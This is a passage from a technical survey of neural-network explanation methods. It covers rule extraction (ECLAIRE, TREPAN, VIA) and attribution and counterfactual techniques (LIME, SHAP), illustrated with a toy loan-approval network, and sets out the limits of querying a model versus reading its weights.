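Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication of rules. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns a separate set of rules that predict the network's decisions directly from that layer. It then learns to predict from the original inputs whether all of a rule's conditions are met, treating this as a single yes/no question. This skips the layers in between and avoids combining separate answers for each condition. The resulting rules decide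 by majority vote. With C5.0 as the rule learner, the running time grows at most with the cube of the number of examples and in proportion to the number of layers, whereas for DeepRED and REM-D it can grow exponentially.

They compared the three methods and a baseline on six tasks. In the baseline, C5.0 learned only from the inputs and the network's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity, number of rules and running time, all averaged over five runs. The DeepRED figures are for a version that uses C5.0.

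| Task | Inputs and outputs only | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
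| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

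ECLAIRE clearly improves on the two older methods, but its advantage over the baseline is less clear. On XOR, this time with a trained network, using the hidden activations helped enormously. On the cancer and physics tasks, it raised fidelity by at most two percentage points and produced two to ten times as many rules. On the letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline. It beat the baseline, with 64.7 percent, only when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also let it draw rules from the input layer.

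Rule sets can also vary greatly in size. REM-D averaged 1,573 rules for receptor status in this comparison, whereas Shams and colleagues had reported a median of 103 for the same task. The settings may have differed, and a few huge rule sets can also pull an average far above the median. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the substitution step, because a small change in the data can produce a different tree and substitution then multiplies the difference.

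### Recent rule extraction

Trieu and Son's system also uses C5.0 to work backwards from the output, but it keeps the rules for every layer instead of substituting the hidden units away. It stores these rules as a logic program, which a solver can run. The program shows how hidden units affect the predictions, which can help developers decide how many units the network needs. Trieu and Son tested the system on two synthetic datasets, but not yet on the kind of large, messy networks where DeepRED failed.

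*Prophecy* (2025) infers rules from the activations in layers that the user can select. *Bern2Edge* (2026) works on networks that learn the shape of their own activation functions, and derives candidate rules from those shapes without fitting trees. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracts M-of-N rules one layer at a time from convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

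Rules about individual units are less useful when a network spreads a concept over many units. Newer tools for language models, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, are meant to address this problem.

### Dividing a decision among the inputs

Attribution methods give each input a number instead of producing rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* describes an early example from the 1990s, the causal index, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and then adds the products. In the original loan network, A's path through h1 contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and its path through h2 contributes −1 × 2 = −2, so its index is 2. B and C each get 4, and D gets 6. A therefore looks half as important as B, even though A, B and C are interchangeable in the network's decisions.

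Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one decision at a time. It starts with the network's score and divides it among the units in the layer before, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then does the same for each of those units until it reaches the inputs. The basic formula is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its link to unit *k* in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance that unit *k* has to share out. The sum in the denominator covers all the units that feed into *k*.

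Take the applicant with yes for A, B and D, whose final sum is 4. Both hidden units contributed 2, so each receives a relevance of 2. At h2, D contributed 3 and A contributed −1, which makes 2 in total:

$$R_D = \frac{3}{2} \times 2 = 3 \qquad R_A = \frac{-1}{2} \times 2 = -1$$

At h1, A and B contributed 2 each, so each gets a relevance of 1. The two amounts for A cancel out. The final scores are 0 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D, which add up to the original 4.

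LRP can show evidence against a decision as well as for it, and the −1 here correctly describes what A did at h2. But the total is misleading because A gets the same score as C, even though this applicant would be refused without A, whereas C made no difference.

The result also depends on the version of the formula. If each hidden unit's threshold counts as another negative contribution, A gets 2, B gets 4, D gets 6 and the thresholds get −8 in total. A's score is now positive, but still only half of B's.

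If the link from A to h2 were missing, the basic formula would assign scores of 1 to A, 1 to B and 2 to D, even though the network's final sum would stay the same for every applicant. LRP scores therefore depend on the model M, not just on the function F it computes. This helps an engineer who wants to trace a calculation, but it could mislead an applicant who wants to know which facts mattered.

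Gradients reveal less about the inside of a model. In the smooth loan network, the gradient of the final sum for this applicant is 0.39 for A, 0.79 for both B and C, and 1.18 for D. C has a high gradient even though its value is no, because a gradient measures how the score would change if the input changed, not how much the input contributed. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 0 for C. For images, researchers often display gradients as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that the output is most sensitive to. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* lists noise as the main drawback of these maps, and researchers have tested whether the maps depend on the network's weights at all.

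The gradients combine the paths through h1 and h2, so they don't show what either unit does. Two networks that return the same score for every input, including fractional values, have the same gradients even if their internals differ. Internal access mainly makes gradients faster to compute. With the weights, a single backward pass gives the gradients for all input values, while estimating them from queries takes roughly one extra query per input value, or about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

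## How do pedagogical methods explain a model by questioning it?

A pedagogical method uses only the model's outputs, so its main task is to choose which inputs to submit. The loan network has only sixteen possible inputs, so the method can submit them all. With a larger model, it has to submit a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and fit a readable model to the outputs. Methods differ in how they choose the inputs and in what kind of readable model they fit.

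### Growing a decision tree: TREPAN

An ordinary decision-tree program such as C4.5 starts with a fixed set of examples. It finds the question that best separates them by class, divides them by their answers, and repeats this for each group. The groups keep shrinking, so the program chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree using very few examples. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm TREPAN avoids this problem by using the network as an oracle, which can label as many new examples as the program needs.

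1. TREPAN runs the training examples through the network and labels each with the network's decision, whatever the true answer was.
2. It picks the branch where the tree has the most fidelity to gain. The score for the end of a branch, *n*, is $f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity covers only those inputs.
3. If too few examples reach that point (fewer than 1,000 in the experiments), TREPAN makes up more and queries the network about them. Each new input must satisfy the conditions on the path to the branch. Otherwise its values are random, and each value appears about as often as it does in the training data.
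4. It finds the best question about a single input, then tries to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question. It adds one condition at a time, and either raises M by one or leaves it alone.
5. It closes a branch when nearly all the inputs there get the same decision, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

In the loan network, suppose that yes and no are equally common for every question on the form and that the answers are unrelated. TREPAN starts with a tree that has no questions and refuses everyone. The best first question is whether the applicant has D. The network refuses everyone without D, so that branch needs no more questions. It approves half of the applicants with D, so "approve if D" matches the network no more often than "refuse everyone" did. But all the remaining uncertainty is now in one branch.

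TREPAN next draws applicants who all have D. A, B and C are equally informative, so it might pick A. A tree limited to single-input questions would approve applicants with D and A, and would need four more questions to get every case right. TREPAN instead extends "A" to "A and B", and then to "at least two of A, B and C", which perfectly separates approved applicants from rejected ones.

| Tree | Questions | Matches out of 16 |
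|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 12 |
| Approve if D | 1 | 12 |
| Approve if D and A | 2 | 14 |
| Approve if D and at least two of A, B, C | 2 | 16 |

This example scores questions by information gain, as Craven's thesis does. The conference paper instead uses the gain ratio, which favours questions that split off a small group. With that formula, the first question becomes "at least three of A, B, C and D" and the second becomes D. This tree also matches all sixteen decisions. Only the first tree happens to mirror the network's two hidden units, but no query could show which tree is closer to the network's own calculation.

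TREPAN can also miss rare exceptions. About 52 identical answers are enough, by the formula in the thesis, for 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs on a branch get the same decision. If one in a hundred applicants on that branch got a different decision, 52 queries would probably include none of them.

Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 questions. For comparison, they also ran C4.5, which learned directly from the data instead of from the network.

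| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 | Questions: TREPAN | Questions: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

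TREPAN's trees gave the correct answer more often than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Counting only their questions makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can list many conditions. They had slightly or considerably more conditions than C4.5's trees on every task except protein-coding DNA, where they had 36 and C4.5's had 155.

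Promoter networks remained difficult to imitate. Across the thesis's six tasks, fidelity ranged from 89.1 percent on promoters to 97.7 percent on voting, and larger trees hardly helped with promoters. Craven attributes this to these networks giving significant weight to many of their 57 inputs, which a small tree cannot reproduce. Banks' models may be easier. Karim and Zhou (2015), whose *X-TREPAN* adapts TREPAN to models that predict quantities as well as classes, mention that Baesens and colleagues had used TREPAN to assess credit risk, with very good accuracy compared with C4.5 and logistic regression.

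### Fitting a simple model near one decision: LIME

If no small tree can describe the whole model, an explainer can settle for one decision and the inputs near it. This is the idea behind LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME chooses the explanation *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

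Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input whose output needs explaining, and *g* is a candidate from a family of simple models, usually weighted sums. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much *g* disagrees with *f* near *x*, with $\pi_x$ setting how much each nearby input counts. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity in *g*. In the paper's experiments, it rules out any *g* that uses more than *K* parts of the input.

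1. LIME describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. The model itself may work with something quite different.
2. It makes variants of the input by removing random parts. In an image, it greys out the patches.
3. It submits each variant *z* to the model and records the output, which can be a probability or just a yes or no.
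4. It gives each variant the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* is the distance from the original input and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. It selects up to *K* parts and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the outputs, by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$.

The explanation consists of the weights in that sum. A positive weight means the part counted towards the output, and a negative one means it counted against it.

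Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. For one message, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the dataset, and LIME revealed this without access to the program's internals. LIME can be slow. Explaining a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop, but each explanation of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

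The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. For the applicant with yes for A, B, C and D, removing answers in every combination produces all sixteen possible applicants. If they all count equally, the best-fitting sum has a weight of 0.5 for D and 0.25 for each of A, B and C. If almost nobody counts except the applicant herself and the four people who differ from her in one answer, D has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. From this narrower explanation, she might conclude that she could lose both A and B and still be accepted, but the network would refuse her.

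Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The chosen parts can't explain some behaviour. For example, no list of patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". And if the model is very irregular even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it, though LIME can measure and report how well its sum fits the sampled variants. *Anchors*, a later method related to LIME, returns an if-then rule instead of weights.

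### Sharing out the output: Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, a family of methods for explaining single outputs. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

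Imagine revealing an applicant's answers one at a time and noting how the expected output changes with each. The order matters, so an answer's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* inputs, *S* is a set of answers already revealed, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only those answers are known. To estimate *v(S)*, the method keeps the known answers fixed, fills in the rest with other applicants' answers, queries the model and averages the outputs.

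If an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and all sixteen applicants are equally likely, the expected output is 0.25 before any answers are known. For the applicant with yes for A, B and D and no for C, revealing D raises it to 0.5, then A raises it to 0.75 and B to 1, while C adds nothing. If C is revealed first instead, its "no" lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0.125. Averaging each answer's effect over all 24 orders gives 0.34 for D, 0.26 each for A and B, and −0.11 for C. These add up to 0.75, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.25.

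C's score is negative even though changing C would not affect the decision. The calculation includes cases where A or B is still unknown, and in those cases a "no" for C reduces the chance of approval. The score would mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change.

The scores also depend on how the method fills in unknown answers. If it always uses "no" instead of averaging over other applicants, A, B and D each get a third and C gets 0. D no longer scores higher than A, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

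Each extra input doubles the number of sets *S*, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP, the query-based method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, tries only some of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does. A set with *s* known answers gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four inputs, Kernel SHAP gives a set with one or three known answers a weight of 1/4, and a set with two a weight of 1/8. It therefore gives nearly blank forms as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to variants close to the original.

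Lundberg and Lee chose these weights because they produce Shapley values, the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a baseline add up to the model's output, a missing input gets a score of zero, and a change that makes an input contribute more never lowers its score. But the proof applies only after someone has decided what counts as a missing input, for example whether to compare an applicant with the average applicant or with a blank form.

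### Finding the smallest change: counterfactual explanations

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has only A and D. A counterfactual explanation would be "If you had also had a yes for B, you would have got the loan." A yes for C would also have been enough. A method produces such explanations by searching for a similar input that leads to a different output and returning the changes.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving them to people affected by automated decisions. They recommend offering several, since the smallest change may not be one that the person can make. For inputs with numerical values, they find the altered input *x′* by minimising

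$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where *y′* is the desired output and *d* is the distance from the original input *x*. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. Their preferred distance adds up the changes to each input, divided by how much that input typically varies between people. It tends to leave most inputs alone, which keeps the explanation short.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the law-school admission test (LSAT). They searched for changes to each student's data that would give an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With their preferred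 distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the explanations became plausible, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

For both black students in the sample, the suggested changes included becoming white, which is direct evidence that the network used race. The explanations for white students left race unchanged, but this doesn't show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual identifies only one set of changes that would alter the prediction.

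### Methods that look inside but describe only inputs and outputs

Despite the title of their paper, "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", Wachter and colleagues searched for explanations with Adam, an optimiser that uses gradients, which are quickest to compute with the network's weights. An outsider without the weights could find the same explanation more slowly by trying many altered inputs, and could check it with a single query.

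Validity interval analysis (VIA), Thrun's method for proving rules about a network, is harder to replace with queries. Consider the smooth version of the loan network, which approves a loan if 2h1 + 2h2 exceeds 3, and the rule "approve if B, C and D are all yes". A can take any value from 0 to 1. VIA assumes that the network refuses such an applicant and looks for a contradiction:

1. Going forward from the inputs, h1 must be between 0.73 and 0.95, and h2 between 0.73 and 0.88. If both had their lowest values, 2h1 + 2h2 would be only 2.92, so a refusal still seems possible.
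2. Going backward from a refusal, h1 + h2 can be at most 1.5. Since h2 is at least 0.73, h1 can be at most 0.77, which requires A to be no more than about 0.10.
3. By the same reasoning, h2 can be at most 0.77, which requires A to be at least about 0.80.

No value of A meets both requirements, so the rule is proved without any queries. The proof covers every value of A between 0 and 1, whereas queries could test only some of them. In Thrun's robot-arm experiment, VIA proved that the arm was safe whenever its second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and its third at most 27.3 degrees, regardless of the other joints' positions. That rule covered 17.1 percent of all possible positions. However, VIA sometimes fails to confirm a true rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately and so allows for combinations of activations that can't occur.

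Karim and Zhou follow several earlier authors in listing VIA as pedagogical, and Thrun stresses that it analyses the network as a whole. But this proof requires the network's weights.

Shapley values for tree-based models raise a similar problem. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which uses the questions in each tree and the number of training examples that went down each branch. Its running time grows with the square of a tree's depth instead of doubling with each added input. For a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs, an explanation took 0.08 seconds.

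When an answer is unknown, Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights them by those training counts. Suppose a tree approves applicants with both D and A, and was trained on 100 people: 40 with both, 10 with only D, 10 with only A and 40 with neither. For an applicant with both, if the tree asks about D first:

- With nothing known, the expected output is 0.4.
- If only D is known, it is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 people on the "D" branch also had A.
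- If only A is known, it is 0.5, because half of the 100 people went down the "D" branch.

D's score is therefore the average of 0.8 − 0.4 and 1 − 0.5, which is 0.45, and A's is 0.15. A tree that tests A first makes the same decision for each person as one that tests D first, but the two scores are swapped. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that such reversals can happen, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees in which an input's score is positive for one and negative for the other. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the inputs a tree tests are independent of the rest.

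*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also explains that the two usual definitions of *v(S)* avoid this because they depend only on the model's function and the data. In this example, both definitions give D and A scores of 0.3 each. So an algorithm can read a tree's structure only to calculate faster the scores that queries would also reveal, or it can return scores that depend on the structure itself. An applicant who gets a list of scores can't tell which kind they are.

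### Which inputs should a method try?

The main objection to pedagogical methods is that their explanations depend on the inputs they submit, and many of those inputs are unrealistic. A method that changes input values independently of one another may give a medical model the record of a pregnant man. The model will return an output, but it was not trained for such cases, and its behaviour on them may have little to do with its behaviour on real patients.

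Craven's experiments show that the way TREPAN draws new examples can greatly affect its fidelity. A version that drew feature values evenly, ignoring how common each value was, had considerably worse fidelity on three of six tasks. On one of them, "telephone", ordinary TREPAN also did badly. Its fidelity was 89.3 percent, compared with over 95 percent when it used only the training examples. The features in that task were closely related, but TREPAN mostly drew their values separately, so the invented examples were misleading. On three other tasks, leaving out the invented examples clearly reduced fidelity.

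Local methods also raise the problem of how far from the original input to query the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a curve of a score against a single input. A straight line fitted near one point slopes upward or downward depending on the width of the region, so one explanation would imply that a person should increase the value and another that they should reduce it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation also involves several sources of uncertainty.

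One reply is to submit only realistic inputs. For Shapley values, this means filling in unknown answers from people who share the known ones, which gives the "conditional" value. The "marginal" value fills them in without regard to the known answers. But the conditional value can credit a question the model never uses. Suppose a model approves exactly those applicants who have D, half of all applicants do, and the form has another question, E, which everyone answers the same way as D. For an approved applicant, the conditional method gives D and E 0.25 each. The marginal method correctly gives D 0.5 and E nothing, but it has to query the model about people who answer D and E differently, and no such people exist.

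Which score is better depends on the purpose. If E were a protected characteristic and a regulator wanted to know whether the model used it, the conditional score would wrongly suggest that the model did. Someone studying which groups tend to get loans would reasonably want E to appear in the explanation.

Unrealistic inputs can also reveal behaviour that realistic ones miss. Suppose only people with D have ever applied to the bank. TREPAN copies the frequencies in the data, so it would never make up an applicant without D. It would return "approve if at least two of A, B and C", which is right for every past applicant but for only twelve of the sixteen possible applicants. Anyone who relied on that rule would mispredict some decisions once the bank began taking applications from people without D.

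The problem remained in 2026. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each input a score, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of these methods rely on assumptions. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six such methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no such method can have every property people might reasonably want, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

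Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist rather than choosing a best method. Researchers would use it to report the assumptions behind their scores, including what a missing input means, what the method compares the input with, and which nearby inputs it tries. This would help readers work out whether two explanations contradict each other or answer different questions. It would not help against dishonesty, because someone who wants to hide how a model works can make explainers of this kind produce misleading explanations.

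The objection also applies to methods that aren't pedagogical. Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-based methods, which Sarpong and Commey's survey also covers, require choices about what to compare an input with or how to divide the output. DeepRED fits its trees to activations from a particular set of examples. VIA is an exception because a rule it proves holds for every input the rule covers. But VIA needs the model's weights, and someone who can only submit queries has to choose which inputs to try.

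## What can each family not find out?

The bank could replace the loan network with a simpler one without changing any decision. Suppose the replacement is a single unit that approves a loan if A + B + C + 2D exceeds 3.5. The sum depends only on D and on how many of A, B and C are yes, so a short table covers all sixteen applicants.

| Yes answers among A, B and C | Applicants without D | Their sum | Applicants with D | Their sum |
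|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Only the four applicants with D and at least two of A, B and C exceed 3.5. The original two-layer network approves the same four.

Someone who sees only the decisions could submit all sixteen applications and still not know which network the bank uses. A pedagogical method would give the same explanation for both networks if it tested them on the same applications. Seeing the scores would help in this case, because the one-unit network's sum can be odd, while the two-layer network's final sum is always 0, 2 or 4. But scores don't always reveal how a network is built. The link from A to h2, for example, doesn't affect any applicant's score.

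An engineer who reads the weights gets a different explanation for each network. The two-layer network runs two tests, one on D and one on the other three answers, and requires a pass on both. The one-unit network adds up points, two for D and one for each of the others, and no part of it corresponds to "at least two of A, B and C".

Each account correctly describes how one network reaches its decisions. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs neither account, because the same changes to their answers would have worked with either network. The accounts matter to someone who plans to change the network. Lowering the one-unit network's threshold to 2.5 would let in anyone with D and one other yes, as well as anyone with A, B and C but no D. No change to the two-layer network's final threshold would produce that policy.

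In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, and that explanations of deep networks can't meet this condition. Páez's first reason is that many settings of the weights perform equally well, so nobody can verify which one produced an output. This is a good argument about outsiders, but the bank can look up the weights in the file it is running. Páez also argues that even when all the weights are visible, it may be unclear what they mean in terms of the original inputs, and this argument is harder to answer.

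### What queries cannot rule out

Suppose a model has refused every applicant that an auditor has tried, and the auditor wants to know whether it refuses everybody. With *n* yes/no inputs, there are $2^n$ possible applicants. As long as one remains untried, the answers so far fit both a model that refuses everybody and a model that approves only that applicant. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because every answer is "refuse" until the auditor finds the exception. The auditor therefore needs $2^n$ queries to be certain that the model refuses everybody. For 40 inputs, that is about 1.1 trillion queries, which would take nearly 35 years at a thousand a second.

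A single unit can create such an exception. It has a weight of 1 for every answer that should be yes and −1 for every answer that should be no, and its threshold is half a point below the number of required yeses. Only one of the 1.1 trillion applications makes it fire, and anyone who reads its weights can write that application down.

Common exceptions are much easier to find. If a model treats one percent of possible applicants differently, 299 random queries have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, no matter how many questions the form has.

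Testers also have to think of the right inputs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this failure. The researchers explained it by finding units inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Queries alone can demonstrate the failure once somebody has thought of labels, but the units give a reason to expect it with other objects and words.

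Assumptions about the model can make querying far cheaper:

- If a yes never counts against an applicant, one query settles the auditor's question. A model that refuses the applicant with yes for everything must refuse everybody.
- If any exception depends on at most five of the answers, it covers at least one in 32 possible applicants, and 95 random queries will probably find it.
- If the model only adds up its inputs and shows its score, *n* + 1 queries recover it, as with the four-input credit model that took five.
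- *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) looks only for Horn rules, which join conditions with "and" and lead to at most one conclusion. On data about the survival of liver-cancer patients, its procedure was twice as fast as a decision-tree algorithm.

Queries alone can't establish the first three assumptions for certain, because a single untried applicant might violate them. Inspecting the weights can sometimes establish them. For example, the one-unit loan network has no negative weights, so a yes can never hurt an applicant. An auditor who learned only this from the bank could find out a great deal with a few queries.

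It also helps if the model is smooth, meaning that its output can't change faster than some known rate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that if such an output reaches a certain height somewhere, it must also be above zero nearby, so random queries in the area are likely to detect it. In their example, about 20,000 queries are used to test whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. The test detects such an effect over 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. By their formula, a single pixel would take only five queries, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together.

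### When attribution scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries because of a theorem they proved about attribution scores, a popular alternative. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

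A model with one input, income, might give an applicant a score of 0.6 and the average applicant 0.4. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be the difference, 0.2. But at the applicant's income, the model's output could be rising with income, or it could have peaked at a slightly lower income and be falling. Both are compatible with these scores, so the applicant can't tell from the positive attribution whether earning more would raise the score. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up several inputs.

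The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

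The result requires that the input can take many values and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires the class of models to include functions that behave as the hypotheses require near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as reasonably large ReLU networks do. The result doesn't cover the loan network, because its inputs have only two values. Even so, C's Shapley value of −0.11 was misleading in a similar way, because the decision for that applicant didn't depend on C.

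To test whether this problem also arises in ordinary trained models, and not only in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

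Later papers examined correlated inputs as a possible source of the trouble. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and that scores for groups of inputs can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking must then be wrong for some models, change between models, or leave the two inputs tied.

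Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object to all methods like SHAP and LIME because they assume that the model has importance scores to discover, and most models don't. They propose networks that calculate a coefficient for each input, multiply the input by it, and add up the products to make the prediction, so the scores are part of the calculation. That makes the scores real, but not necessarily useful. One version classified simple images accurately, but its scores located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance.

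### How hard is it to find the shortest rules?

A list of rules can reproduce every decision, which a few scores usually can't, but keeping the list short is difficult. Formally, the problem is to determine, given a table of the model's decisions for all $2^n$ inputs and a number *k*, whether a list of at most *k* "and" rules can approve exactly the inputs the model approves.

For the loan network, the answer is yes if *k* is 3 and no if it is 2. Three applicants each need a separate rule: one with yes only for A, B and D, one with yes only for A, C and D, and one with yes only for B, C and D. A rule that covered two of them would have to ignore two of the answers A, B and C, so it would also approve somebody with yes only for D and one other question.

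In general, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed list quickly, but no known method finds one quickly for every table, even relative to the table's enormous size. The usual shortcut is to keep adding the rule that covers the most remaining approvals. On some tables, the resulting list is longer than necessary by a factor that grows with the number of inputs.

This difficulty affects both families, since the problem starts with every query already answered. Starting from the weights avoids writing out the table, but the work can still be hard. Wurm proved that even checking finished rules against a network is co-NP-complete. For a single unit, the smallest set of answers that guarantees a decision is easy to find by taking the largest contributions first. In the one-unit loan network, D and any two other yeses add up to 4, which guarantees approval. For networks with hidden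 layers, no known method finds that set quickly in every case.

Sometimes no short list of correct rules exists. In eight-input XOR, changing any one input reverses the decision, so a correct "and" rule must check all eight. Each of the 128 approved combinations needs its own rule, for a total of 1,024 conditions. DeepRED's rules for this task had exactly that many, the fewest a correct list of "and" rules could have.

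### Do explanations from inside a model depend on what it learned?

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered, often look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network learned to give over 95 percent of the training images their shuffled labels, so a map that explained the network trained on the correct labels should have looked different for this one.

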